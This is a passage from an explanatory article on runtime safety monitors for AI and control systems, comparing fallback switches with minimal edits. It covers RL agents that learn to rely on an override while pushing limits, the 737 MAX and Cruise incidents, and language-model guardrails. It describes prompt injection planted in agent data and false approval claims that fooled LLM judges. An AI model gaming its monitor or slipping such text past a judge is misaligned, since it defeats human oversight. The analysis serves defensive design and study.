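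Overrides can also raise an agent's reward, for example by preventing a crash that would end the run. This gives the agent a reason to rely on the monitor. Some of the docking agents in the ablation study by Hamilton and colleagues came to do so. The study covered 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, override and training set-up, with ten random seeds for each.

The table shows how often agents completed the two-dimensional docking task after training with PPO, one of the study's two learning algorithms. The penalty is a small amount subtracted from the reward whenever the override intervenes.

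| Override used in training | No penalty: success with it on, off | With penalty: success with it on, off | With penalty: share of steps over a speed limit with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, formula | 85%, 83% | 88%, 89% | 0.2% |
| Switch, simulated fallback | 92%, 34% | 73%, 46% | 36% |
| Edit, formula | 96%, 23% | 93%, 80% | 39% |
| Edit, simulated fallback | 96%, 19% | 95%, 77% | 43% |

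Without a penalty, agents trained with edits had the highest success rates with the override on and the lowest with it off. Agents trained with the formula-based edit had their commands changed on about 88% of steps. They had learned to push against the speed limit and rely on the filter to slow them down.

Success rates alone can hide this. Agents trained with the formula-based switch and no penalty docked almost as often with the override off, but they broke a speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps. Adding the penalty almost eliminated these violations. It helped much less with the other three overrides. For example, agents trained with the formula-based edit and a penalty still docked 80% of the time with the override off, but they were speeding on 39% of steps. A developer who runs this test should therefore count violations as well as completed tasks.

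The switch with a simulated fallback also created a lot of dependence, so the study doesn't show that edits always create more than switches. Chance also played a large part. Hamilton and colleagues found that some seeds produced dependent agents and others did not, under the same conditions. For each of the four types, they also trained a separate batch of agents with no override, penalising violations directly. These batches should have performed alike, yet their success rates ranged from 68% to 93%, so small differences between rows of the table mean little. The fall from 96% to 23% is much better evidence, because it compares the same agents with the override on and off.

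Dependence on the override also varied by task. On the pendulum, PPO agents showed no dependence unless the training software recorded the override's actions as the agent's own. In three-dimensional docking, with three of the four override types, agents trained with a penalty did about equally well with the override on or off. The fourth type, an edit with a simulated fallback, intervened on almost every step and stopped nearly all agents from docking, including some that docked 80% of the time without it. Agents trained with the other algorithm, SAC, rarely docked, so their success rates are weak evidence about dependence.

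Hamilton and colleagues got their most consistent results by training without an override and penalising violations. This is practical in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. They recommend an override with a penalty when training has to stay safe throughout.

### Keeping the filter or removing it

Depending on the monitor does no harm while the monitor stays in place and works. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent that trains with a perfect filter and keeps using it can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind. A perfect filter stops every unsafe action without changing any safe one, so the best safe strategy remains available to the agent.

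Adding a filter only after training works less well than training with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter looks for a safe action close to the proposed one and uses a fallback if it finds none. In simulation, robots that trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided violations in 90%.

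The researchers then added the same filter to robots trained without it by four other methods. The share of games without a violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates barely changed. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, the filter lowered the win rate for three of the four methods by 10 to 22 points. These robots kept proposing unsafe actions, and the constant corrections disrupted their play. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in performance on a simulated driving task, where the average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the agent did not train through its filter.

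Other developers want to remove the filter after training, for example because a humanoid robot's sensors are too noisy for it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained agents to steer around obstacles in simulation and tested each on 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Edit filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
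| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, agents that had trained with the filter but no penalty did worse than agents that had never had a filter. Nearly all of the ability to work without the filter came from the penalty, which grows with the size of the correction. Training with both the filter and the penalty added less than one point over the penalty alone, or about four points when the researchers made the agent's movements less predictable.

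A penalty can also teach an agent to avoid a switch. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) deducted 100 points from the reward each time a simple fallback took over. Their simulated quadrotor never triggered the fallback in the final tests, even when they made it 30% heavier or lighter. Those tests therefore couldn't establish whether the fallback would have saved the quadrotor, and the mathematical check on the fallback had failed at the control interval they chose. Another of their agents, which balanced a pole on a cart, needed the override on 0.04% of steps in normal conditions but on almost 14% when the system was 30% lighter, so rare overrides in normal conditions are a poor reason to remove a monitor.

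All these penalties relied on monitors that calculated or estimated danger from physical measurements. When the monitor is a language model judging text, an agent can avoid the penalty either by acting safely or by finding unsafe actions that the monitor accepts. A developer who trains with such a penalty therefore needs a safety check that is not used in training.

None of these training experiments had an agent trying to defeat its own monitor. Wu and colleagues call a robot "exploitable" if an opposing robot can take advantage of its weaknesses. They measure this by how far the strongest opponent in their pool outscores it. The lead was 0.11 for robots trained with the filter and at least 0.54 for the others, on a scale where 1 means the opponent wins every game.

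A developer could adapt that measure by training a second agent to cause as much harm as possible while the override is running, then comparing the harm it causes under a switch and under an edit. Each figure would be a lower bound on the worst-case harm, because a better adversary might do more damage. Ray cites AI control research as closely related work because it studies trusted monitors overseeing models that may be working against them.

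### When overrides change what the agent tries next

Developers often measure a monitor's error rates on recordings of an agent running without one. Ray proves that these rates cannot determine how well the monitor will work once it starts overriding the agent. The proof uses two systems that each run for two steps. They behave identically with the monitor off, and the monitor makes the same errors on both. But if the monitor blocks the first step, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The second system takes more intervention to keep safe, and a developer cannot tell from recordings made without overrides which system they have.

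The difference can be large. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of violations, and an agent makes a single forbidden transfer in every recording because nothing stopped it the first time. If the agent gives up after a block, the transfer gets through 10% of the time. If it keeps trying and each attempt has the same independent 10% chance, the result depends on how many attempts the design allows:

| After the monitor catches an attempt | Possible attempts | Chance that one gets through |
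|---|---|---|
| Fallback keeps control until the job ends | 1 | 10% |
| Agent continues until it has had 3 blocks | 3 | 27% |
| Agent continues until it has had 20 blocks | 20 | 88% |

A monitor that catches a request once will probably catch an exact repeat, so an agent that simply tries again should have a lower chance of success than the table shows. If the agent varies its requests, its chance is closer to the table's figure. The strongest reason to accept the drawbacks of a latch is that a latched fallback blocks later attempts as well as the first. A minimal edit leaves the agent in control, so it needs a separate limit on retries.

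Ray also tested the effect on a small language-model agent. In the test cases, text planted in the agent's data was meant to steer it into harmful actions. Without a monitor, the attack succeeded in 45 of 949 runs. A strict monitor cut the number of successful attacks to 4, but it intervened on 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter monitor intervened on 12% of calls and cut successful attacks to 30, a reduction that could be due to chance.

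Ray then compared runs of the same 389 cases with and without the lighter monitor. The attack succeeded only without the monitor in 29 cases and only with it in 22. Ray treats the 22 cases as direct evidence that interventions change what the agent does next. Some could be ordinary variation between runs, which a developer can estimate by running the unmonitored agent twice. The monitor's error rate on recordings would not have revealed any of these 22 cases.

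### When someone alters what the judge reads

A monitor that judges text has a further weakness, because somebody may be able to change the text without changing the action. Ray derives a limit on the damage. Suppose a developer has set the judge's threshold on normal examples so that the chance of an unsafe action during a job is at most δ. The job has H steps, and altered text can raise the judge's miss rate by at most η at any step. Then:

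chance of an unsafe job ≤ δ + H·η

If the target δ is 5%, the job has H = 20 steps and altered text adds η = 2 percentage points to the miss rate, the limit rises from 5% to 45%. The developer can compensate by setting a stricter threshold only if η is smaller than δ/H, which here is 0.25 percentage points.

The increases Ray measured were far larger. Adding a short false claim of prior approval to the judge's input raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges; results for the other three were inconclusive. With an increase of 20 points per step, the formula gives no useful limit for a 20-step job. The experiment used one fixed threshold and gave the judges short task descriptions instead of full tool calls, so it shows that these judges were vulnerable but not how they would perform in a real deployment.

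If the judge misses an action, neither a switch nor an edit starts, so the choice between them does not matter. Altered text could also make a harmless action look dangerous. Under a latched switch, an outsider could then hand control to the fallback without the agent's help. Ray's formula does not cover this because it counts only missed violations.

One defence is to tell the judge where each instruction came from. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised call as riskier in about 97% of pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 56%, and one with half a billion did no better than guessing. The software that delivers the text has to label the source, since an attacker who can write to the judge's input could otherwise add a false label.

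## Checking what happens when the monitor's model is wrong

A monitor can fail even when nobody tampers with it. It relies on a model of the system it protects, and that model may be wrong about the brakes, the road or a sensor. Both designs need four kinds of information, but they use them differently:

| What the monitor must know | Switch to a fallback | Minimal edit |
|---|---|---|
| The system's dynamics | where the agent's action would lead, and whether the fallback could recover from there | also how much each possible change to the action would alter the result |
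| The present state | needed to decide when to take over | needed at every step to calculate the correction |
| The rule | covers only what somebody wrote down | the same |
| How the fallback will behave | everything after the takeover depends on it | needed if the constraints come from a fallback's path, or if a fallback handles infeasibility |

Errors about the present state or the rule harm both designs. If the speedometer reads too low, for example, either monitor acts too late.

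Errors about the effect of an action tend to harm edits more than fallbacks. Suppose a car is on ice and turns only a third as much as the monitor's model predicts. An edit filter may correctly detect that the car is heading for an obstacle but make far too small a steering correction. A fallback that brakes in a straight line does not rely on the steering prediction, although it can still fail if the model overestimates the tyres' grip.

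Errors about the fallback do more harm when the monitor switches to it than when the monitor edits the agent's actions. For example, a drone's fallback might be to hover using satellite positioning that has just failed. If the monitor switches to the fallback near a wall, the drone may drift into it. An edit filter with a ready-made formula would leave the agent flying, perhaps with a working camera, and would only slow its approach to the wall.

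### The car with weaker brakes

As before, the car starts at rest 1.75 units from the wall, the agent always demands full throttle, and the monitor checks continuously. This time, one number in the monitor's model is wrong. Every braking command produces 20% less deceleration than the monitor predicts, while the throttle works normally.

The switch takes over after 1.32 seconds, when the car is 0.875 units from the wall and v² is 1.75. Braking at a constant rate reduces v² by twice the deceleration times the distance covered, so when the car reaches the wall:

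v² = 1.75 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.35

The car therefore hits the wall at a speed of about 0.59. With the brakes the monitor expected, it would have stopped exactly there.

Simulating the edit filter requires numerical integration because its command changes continuously. With a gain k of 10, the filter starts reducing the throttle at 1.23 seconds. The weak brakes make h fall faster than its model predicts, and h reaches 0 at 1.5 seconds, when the car is 0.66 units from the wall and moving at a speed of 1.15. From then on, satisfying the constraint would require more than full braking. Even if the monitor brakes fully, the car hits the wall at a speed of about 0.5.

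With k = 1, the car stays short of the wall, at a distance of 0.11 units after 3 seconds and 0.03 after 4, compared with 0.14 and 0.05 when the brakes work properly. The filter's model does not account for the weak brakes, but the filter keeps measuring the car's speed and distance, and it commands more braking when the car slows less than expected. It never commands more than about 59% of full strength, so it could still brake much harder if necessary. The switch cannot compensate in this way because it starts with full braking.

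The k = 1 filter avoids a crash mainly because it starts slowing the car 0.66 seconds before the switch would act. This doesn't show that edits cope better with a wrong model, because the k = 10 filter is also an edit and the car still crashes with it.

A switch can have a margin too. Suppose the designer computes the safe set for brakes at 80% strength. The car then needs a distance of v²/1.6 to stop, and the safety measure becomes:

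h = −1.6x − v²

This reaches 0 after 1.25 seconds, when the car is 0.97 units from the wall and v² is 1.56. Braking at 0.8 over that distance removes all of it, and the car stops at the wall. Here are all the runs with the weaker brakes, including an edit filter that uses the new safe set:

| Monitor | Brake strength it assumes | First override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 100% | 1.32 s | hits the wall at 0.59 |
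| Edit, k = 10 | 100% | 1.23 s | hits the wall at about 0.5 |
| Edit, k = 1 | 100% | 0.66 s | stays short of the wall |
| Switch | 80% | 1.25 s | stops at the wall |
| Edit, k = 10 | 80% | 1.15 s | stays short of the wall |

Moving the first override less than a tenth of a second earlier keeps both the switch and the k = 10 filter from failing. In this example, the size of the margin matters more than the choice between switching and editing.

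The gentle filter's margin is also limited. With brakes at half strength, the k = 1 filter designed for full strength hits the wall at about 0.25, and the switch hits it at 0.94. A low gain provides a margin by accident, and the designer has to work out how large an error it can absorb, whereas the safe set for 80% brakes comes with a stated limit.

### A sensor that reads too far

A low gain helps much less with a constant sensor error. Suppose the brakes are fine, but the distance sensor always reads 0.2 units too far. The switch brakes too late, and the car hits the wall at a speed of 0.63. With k = 1, the car hits it at about 0.28.

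Lowering the gain further would reduce the impact speed but could not prevent the impact. As in the earlier runs, the car would keep creeping towards the monitor's estimate of the wall's position, which is 0.2 units behind the real wall. When the brakes are weak, the measurements show that the car is going too fast, and the filter can respond. A constant error in the distance doesn't show up this way, because the readings are consistent with each other.

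The remedy is again to add a margin, this time of at least 0.2 units to the wall's position, or to check the sensor against a second one. Either remedy works for both designs.

### Safe sets that allow for errors

Designers can build such margins systematically if they can state how large the errors may be. They replace the model's single prediction with a range, such as brakes at 80% to 100% strength or a wind of up to 10 metres per second. In *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2021) call a set of states *robustly forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it stays inside under every disturbance in the stated range. A *robust safe set* is a robustly forward invariant set in which no state breaks a safety rule.

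For a switch, the designer has to show that the fallback can keep the system in the robust safe set under every possible disturbance. For an edit filter, the barrier constraint must hold for every possible disturbance, and some allowed action must always satisfy it.

Before putting the worst case into the constraint, the designer has to shrink the safe set. Suppose a disturbance can cancel up to 0.2 of the car's braking. If the filter keeps the original formula, h = −2x − v², the car needs braking of 1.2 at the edge of the safe set to be sure of staying inside. The brakes can supply only 1, so the program is infeasible where the car most needs it. With h = −1.6x − v², which gives a smaller safe set, full braking is enough at the edge even if the disturbance cancels a fifth of it.

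Infinitely many disturbances lie between no wind and a strong wind, and each would add a constraint. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the range of disturbances has flat sides, like a box, the filter needs to check only its corners. The number of corners doubles with each independent disturbance, so a box for ten disturbances has 1,024. Abate and colleagues' method avoids this growth by using one constraint for each face of the safe set, however many disturbances there are.

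The same method handles uncertain measurements. The monitor receives a box of possible states that is certain to contain the true one, instead of a single state, and chooses an action that is safe for every state in the box that lies within the safe set. If the car's distance from the wall is 8 units give or take 0.5, and its speed is 3 give or take 0.2, the worst case is 7.5 units away at speed 3.2. The safety measure h is then 4.8 instead of 7, so an edit filter permits less throttle. In a simulation with random disturbances, the box sometimes extended beyond the safe set, but the true state stayed within the safe set. Each correction took about 3 milliseconds to compute.

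All of these guarantees end at the stated range. A monitor designed for brakes at 80% or better promises nothing at 70%.

### Why long recoveries are harder to predict

When a monitor simulates the fallback's recovery, a small uncertainty grows along the path. If the brakes may be anywhere from 80% to 100% of full strength, the possible stopping points spread out quickly as speed increases:

| Speed | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Spread |
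|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 to 2.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 8 to 10 | 2 |

A recovery that lasts four times as long has sixteen times the uncertainty in where it ends. Simulating only one path, with the brakes performing as expected, would not show any of this uncertainty.

A *reachable set* contains every state the system could be in at a given time, for every disturbance in the stated range. The exact set is usually hard to compute, so engineers compute a simpler shape, such as a box, that is sure to contain it. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, used such boxes in a switch for a spacecraft that must keep pointing within a set angle of a target direction. At each control step, the monitor:

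1. computes a box containing every state the spacecraft could reach if it followed the agent's command for a short time;
2. computes a series of further boxes for the states it could reach if the fallback then took over;
3. allows the agent's command only if every box obeys the pointing rule and the last one fits inside a robust safe set computed in advance.

The researchers tested this on a spacecraft simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where a person with a joystick acted as the agent. The monitor took about a millisecond per update, roughly a hundredth of the time available. The safe set computed in advance was smaller than necessary, because limited torque makes a large one hard to find. Adding the boxes let the spacecraft leave that set as long as it was guaranteed to be able to return.

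Boxes also make a monitor more conservative. A box around a drone's possible positions may include a corner that is both the furthest left and the highest, even if no disturbance could take the drone there. If that corner touches an obstacle, the monitor overrides the agent unnecessarily. Longer recoveries need larger boxes, so they produce more of these false alarms, which is another reason to find a large safe region in advance.

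A reachable set also depends on any assumption that its designers did not replace with a range of possibilities. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for one-tenth-scale model racing cars that switches to a safety controller if the car's reachable set touches an obstacle or an opponent's reachable set. The monitor assumes that the opponent will briefly keep its current speed and direction. If the opponent swerves, it can leave its predicted set, and the calculation no longer guarantees anything.

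### The cost of allowing for more

Every allowance for error reduces the agent's freedom. If the car's brakes work fully but its designer planned for 80% strength, a switch that brakes to a halt stops the car 0.19 units short of the wall. If the designer planned for 50% strength, the switch takes over at 1.08 seconds and the car stops 0.58 units short, a third of its starting distance from the wall.

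The range should therefore come from measurements where possible. A designer who tests the brakes on wet and dry roads and never finds them below 85% has a reason to plan for 80% rather than 50%. The monitor could also estimate the brakes' strength during the journey and adjust the safe set, but safety would then also depend on the estimate.

Some monitors learn their model and try to measure where it is unreliable. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained several neural networks to predict what a simulated robot would do next, and treated the model as uncertain where the predictions differed widely. They then trained an edit filter to keep the robot away from uncertain states as well as from failures such as falling over. As the robot collected more data within the permitted region, the model improved there, and the next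 version of the filter could be less restrictive.

On two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and walking on two legs, the method cut failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods. Its caution is temporary, which is an advantage over a fixed margin. But several networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, for example if none of the data came from icy ground. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety in the model carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate in the regions treated as certain. Learned monitors can also overestimate an agent's chance of recovering, so their predictions are worth testing separately.

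### Checking the sensors

A robust safe set protects against errors within a stated range, but a broken sensor can be wrong by any amount. Engineers handle this with *integrity checks*, which look for signs that the monitor's information is unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues describe two simple ones. In one, a component sends a regular "heartbeat" signal, and a missing signal indicates a failure. In the other, the software tests whether each reading is within a reasonable range.

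These checks miss a faulty sensor that keeps sending plausible values. Comparing it with another sensor can reveal the problem, but with only two sensors the software cannot determine which one is wrong. With a third, the software can use the two that agree, unless both are wrong for the same reason, such as ice or a shared calibration mistake.

The designer also has to decide what the monitor should do after a check fails. The F-16's ground-collision system stays inactive in that case, because a wrong recovery can be deadly. With a faulty navigation unit, the autopilot might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. There is also usually a pilot who can fly the aircraft without the system.

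If the distance sensor fails as the car approaches a wall, switching off the monitor would leave nothing to stop an agent that always commands full throttle. It would be better to brake while the last good reading still shows enough room to stop. The right choice for a given system depends on whether a missing override or a mistaken one is more dangerous.

### Repeated corrections: the Boeing 737 MAX

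Automatic corrections based on a faulty sensor contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, when the wing meets the air steeply, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added software called MCAS, which restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots kept flying the plane while MCAS acted, so it was closer to an edit than to a switch to a fallback.

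MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, which took off from Jakarta in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation. At one point it showed 18 degrees while the right sensor showed −3. An 18-degree reading is possible in flight, so a range check might well have accepted it. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault before the aircraft left the runway, since the flight recorder logged the difference during the take-off run.

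MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used the electric trim switch to bring it back up. The FAA's review of the crashes (2020) says that releasing this switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. So the captain's attempts to undo each correction allowed MCAS to make another. The flight recorder logged 17 activations in one stretch of just over four minutes.

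The captain countered them well enough to hold the aircraft's altitude, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too small to keep the corrections from accumulating. Near the end the first officer was pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds (about 46 kilograms) of force, and the aircraft was still descending. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 a faulty reading from a single sensor again activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

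The FAA required changes that address separate parts of the failure:

- The software compares both sensors, and MCAS ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees.
- MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes high, and the pilot's trim switch no longer resets it.
- MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

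The comparison is an integrity check, and the other two changes limit the damage if a false reading gets past it. In the original design, each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so limiting each correction did not limit the total movement. The same can happen with any monitor that makes many small edits, such as one that keeps lowering a server's memory allowance because of a faulty load reading. A designer can cap the total change and require a fresh check before the monitor goes further.

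The safety case also depended on a prediction of how pilots would respond if MCAS went wrong. They were the backup, but neither the manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that the assumptions about how crews would respond to repeated activations "turned out to be incorrect". The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had stopped the corrections by cutting off power to the stabiliser trim, so the backup could work, but not reliably. The FAA later required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

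Unlike a minimal edit, MCAS did not test whether the pilot's command was safe or calculate the closest safe command. A real edit filter would have recalculated its correction from the stabiliser's present position, but it would have used the same false angle-of-attack reading, so it might still have kept pushing the nose down. A switch triggered by that sensor could have been just as dangerous, since the normal recovery from a stall also lowers the nose. The crashes are strong evidence against trusting one sensor and against letting a system repeat its correction without limit, but they are not evidence that edits are worse than switches.

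### The wrong manoeuvre: the Cruise robotaxi

A fallback can also make things worse when the monitor misjudges the situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but also hit her, and stopped with her underneath.

The taxi then tried to pull over. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour with the pedestrian still underneath, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits later that month. In its November recall report to the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said the taxi moved because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and its response to such a crash was to leave the flow of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this response.

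Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, since a car standing in traffic may cause another. But it is safe only if nobody is under or directly in front of the car. A designer could have tested the steering and braking perfectly and still missed the danger, because the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. Designers therefore have to verify the conditions for starting a fallback as well as how the car carries it out. One safeguard is to keep the car stationary and call a person unless there is positive evidence that the path is clear.

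Staying still is not always safe either. A car that stops on a railway crossing has to move, even if its sensor readings are uncertain. A monitor with more than one fallback needs enough information about the situation to choose between them. It may choose wrongly, a risk that the F-16's single manoeuvre avoids.

The Cruise case only partly resembles a switch. The pull-over was a planned response within the driving software, not a takeover from an unsafe agent by a separately verified controller. The taxi had already stopped, so there was no dangerous command to override. An edit filter with the same wrong model of the crash would have had no basis for stopping the car from pulling away, because the model would not have shown that anyone was there.

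## What experiments and deployments with language-model agents show

The studies that directly compared a switch with a minimal edit, such as the spacecraft-docking study, used simulated machines. In experiments with language-model agents, Pandya and colleagues compared a switch with a block, and two studies from 2026 measured how blocking affects agents that call software tools. None of these three tested a minimal edit, so their results inform the choice between the two designs but don't settle it.

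### A fallback that reads text

Pandya and colleagues built their guardrail, ReGuard, from a small language model with about a billion parameters. In their main test, an agent steers a simulated car past two round obstacles. Every half second, the agent reads a text description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses to steer left, straight or right. The car always moves at 10 metres per second, so the agent cannot brake.

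Let ℓ be the distance from the car to the nearest obstacle or road edge, which becomes negative once the car has hit something or left the road. The guardrail estimates this quantity:

V = max over steering policies of (min over time of ℓ)

V is the smallest gap the car would ever have if it steered as well as possible from now on. States with V of at least 0 make up the safe set, just as states with h of at least 0 did for the car approaching a wall. The researchers had no formula for computing V from text, so they trained the model by reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each steering choice. The monitor and the fallback both use these estimates. The guardrail allows the agent's choice if its value is positive. Otherwise it switches to the fallback, which is the choice with the highest value.

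For the driving task, training also rewarded reaching the end of the course. The fallback can therefore finish the job itself, unlike the F-16's pull-up, which only gets the aircraft away from the ground. The researchers first let each policy drive throughout, with no agent to override:

| Policy driving the car | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Same training as ReGuard, with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
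| Trained to copy that policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard, reading text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard did about 8 percentage points worse when it worked from text than when it had full access to the state. The policy trained on a language model's ratings did far worse because that model was poor at judging which actions were safe. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may well drive better without special training.

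ReGuard was weaker as a monitor. The researchers checked its verdicts by allowing a proposed action and then giving the fallback control. The monitor had accepted 99% of the actions after which the fallback kept the car safe, but it had also accepted 44% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover, which gives it a true-negative rate of 0.56.

These mistakes happen because the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. It rejected only 1% of the actions that the best available policy could have survived. A Simplex monitor avoids such mistakes by proving that the fallback can recover, whereas ReGuard has only a learned estimate. A designer could require a value well above 0 before accepting an action, but the monitor would then reject more safe actions.

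### Stopping, and taking over too late

In the second driving experiment, the researchers applied the same guardrail, without retraining it, to three language models of increasing size. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, that they had retrained on 200,000 driving examples. LlamaGuard has no fallback, so when it detected danger, it blocked the agent by stopping the run.

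Stopping produced the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the car could hit anything. A real car moving at 10 metres per second would have continued towards the obstacle. The problem is visible in the success rate, because a run that ends early never reaches the goal. The agents reached the goal no more often with LlamaGuard than with no monitor, while all three had their highest success rate with ReGuard. Anyone testing a block on a moving system should keep the simulation running after the block and count unfinished runs separately from safe ones.

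The researchers then gave LlamaGuard a fallback, the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove throughout. This policy is better than ReGuard's own fallback, but it barely improved the success rate. LlamaGuard called the fallback too late because its training examples recorded only whether the very next action caused a failure.

The dimensions of the course show how little time there is. Each obstacle has a radius of 10 metres, and the car's tightest turn has a radius of 12. A car heading straight for the centre of an obstacle must start turning at least 8.4 metres before the edge to miss it. It covers 5 metres between decisions. Suppose it is 9 metres from the edge and the agent chooses to go straight:

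1. The next position is 4 metres from the edge. The car has not hit anything, so a monitor that looks one step ahead allows the action.
2. At 4 metres, going straight would cause a collision, and the monitor calls the fallback.
3. The fallback turns as sharply as it can, but it needed 8.4 metres and the car hits the obstacle.

A monitor that estimated V correctly would have taken over at 9 metres. Taking over later is the same mistake as waiting for the car approaching a wall to leave the constraint set, and a better fallback cannot correct it. A developer who buys a monitor and a fallback from different suppliers should therefore test them together.

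The experiment is good evidence that a switch with a matched monitor beats stopping when the system cannot stand still. It doesn't show how well an edit would have worked. An edit could have changed the agent's direction to the nearest acceptable one, but with only three directions available, it could not have differed much from the switch.

### Shopping and giving advice

The shopping task required an agent to bring an online cart below a budget of $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. An agent can fail by using its five removals on cheap items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. Three smaller Llama models, used without extra training, succeeded with four or five, and the larger GPT-4o succeeded with seven. Eight carts are too few to rank these models. ReGuard chose every action itself, so the task tested the fallback but not switching to it from another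 agent.

In the advice task, the guardrail could only advise the driver, a human simulated by another language model. When the monitor judged the driver's intended steering unsafe, ReGuard wrote a sentence of advice. The driver reached the goal in 44.9% of runs without advice and 64.2% with it, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. A second simulated driver did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent. Its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but it still failed in 57.1% of runs.

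The researchers included the correct steering direction in ReGuard's prompt, so ReGuard supplied only the wording of the advice. The driver could also ignore the advice, so this was a switch only in a loose sense.

To write this advice, ReGuard takes the score that the language model it was built from gives each possible next word and adds its own safety value, multiplied by 38. This blending keeps the advice readable, because a model trained only for safety tends to produce gibberish. It is not a minimal edit, because the model ReGuard was built from is not the driver it is trying to influence, so blending does not keep the advice close to the driver's own choice. ReGuard did not use blending in the driving task.

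Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably detects harmful outcomes, and separate training for each safety rule. Training took between 66 and 150 hours on a single graphics processor, which is a modest amount of computing, but few developers have a simulator that can detect whether an email has damaged a business relationship.

### Blocking can raise task success

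Blocking an airline's customer-service agent increased the number of tasks completed, whereas stopping the car did not. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used a benchmark in which an agent changes and cancels bookings for simulated customers. The agent is told to follow a document containing the airline's rules, but the booking software carries out any properly formatted request, even one the rules forbid. In 78% of the failures observed with a small model, GPT-4o mini, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

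The researchers added four rules in ordinary code that check each change against the database before it takes effect. If a change breaks a rule, the code blocks it and returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. These checks raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five runs each, and a repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

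Blocking works here because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. If the rules forbid a cancellation, the correct database still contains the booking, so blocking the cancellation keeps the database correct. The largest gain, from 13.8% to 33.1%, was on the 26 tasks where a rule blocked something. On the other 24, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

The four rules were far from equally good. The researchers compared each blocked change with the benchmark's reference solution:

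| What the rule blocks | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking that is not eligible | 161 | 100% |
| Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 78% |
| Changing baggage against the allowance | 42 | 5% |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation rule. In one task, the customer makes a false claim to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the rules succeeded in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16. The code looks up the booking, so the false claim doesn't affect its decision. The baggage rule was also enforced in code, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42.

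Correctly blocking an action doesn't always help the agent finish its task. In one task, the agent kept hitting the same rejection and failed all five runs. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the rules raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but results got worse on three tasks where the rules had intervened. The researchers ran that comparison only once, with five runs per task, so the evidence is weaker than for the small model.

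In a test of similar rules on a retail benchmark whose tools already refuse forbidden changes, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, although a bug in the new rules had blocked some corrected attempts that the tools would have accepted. Such checks are worth adding where the software doesn't enforce the policy itself.

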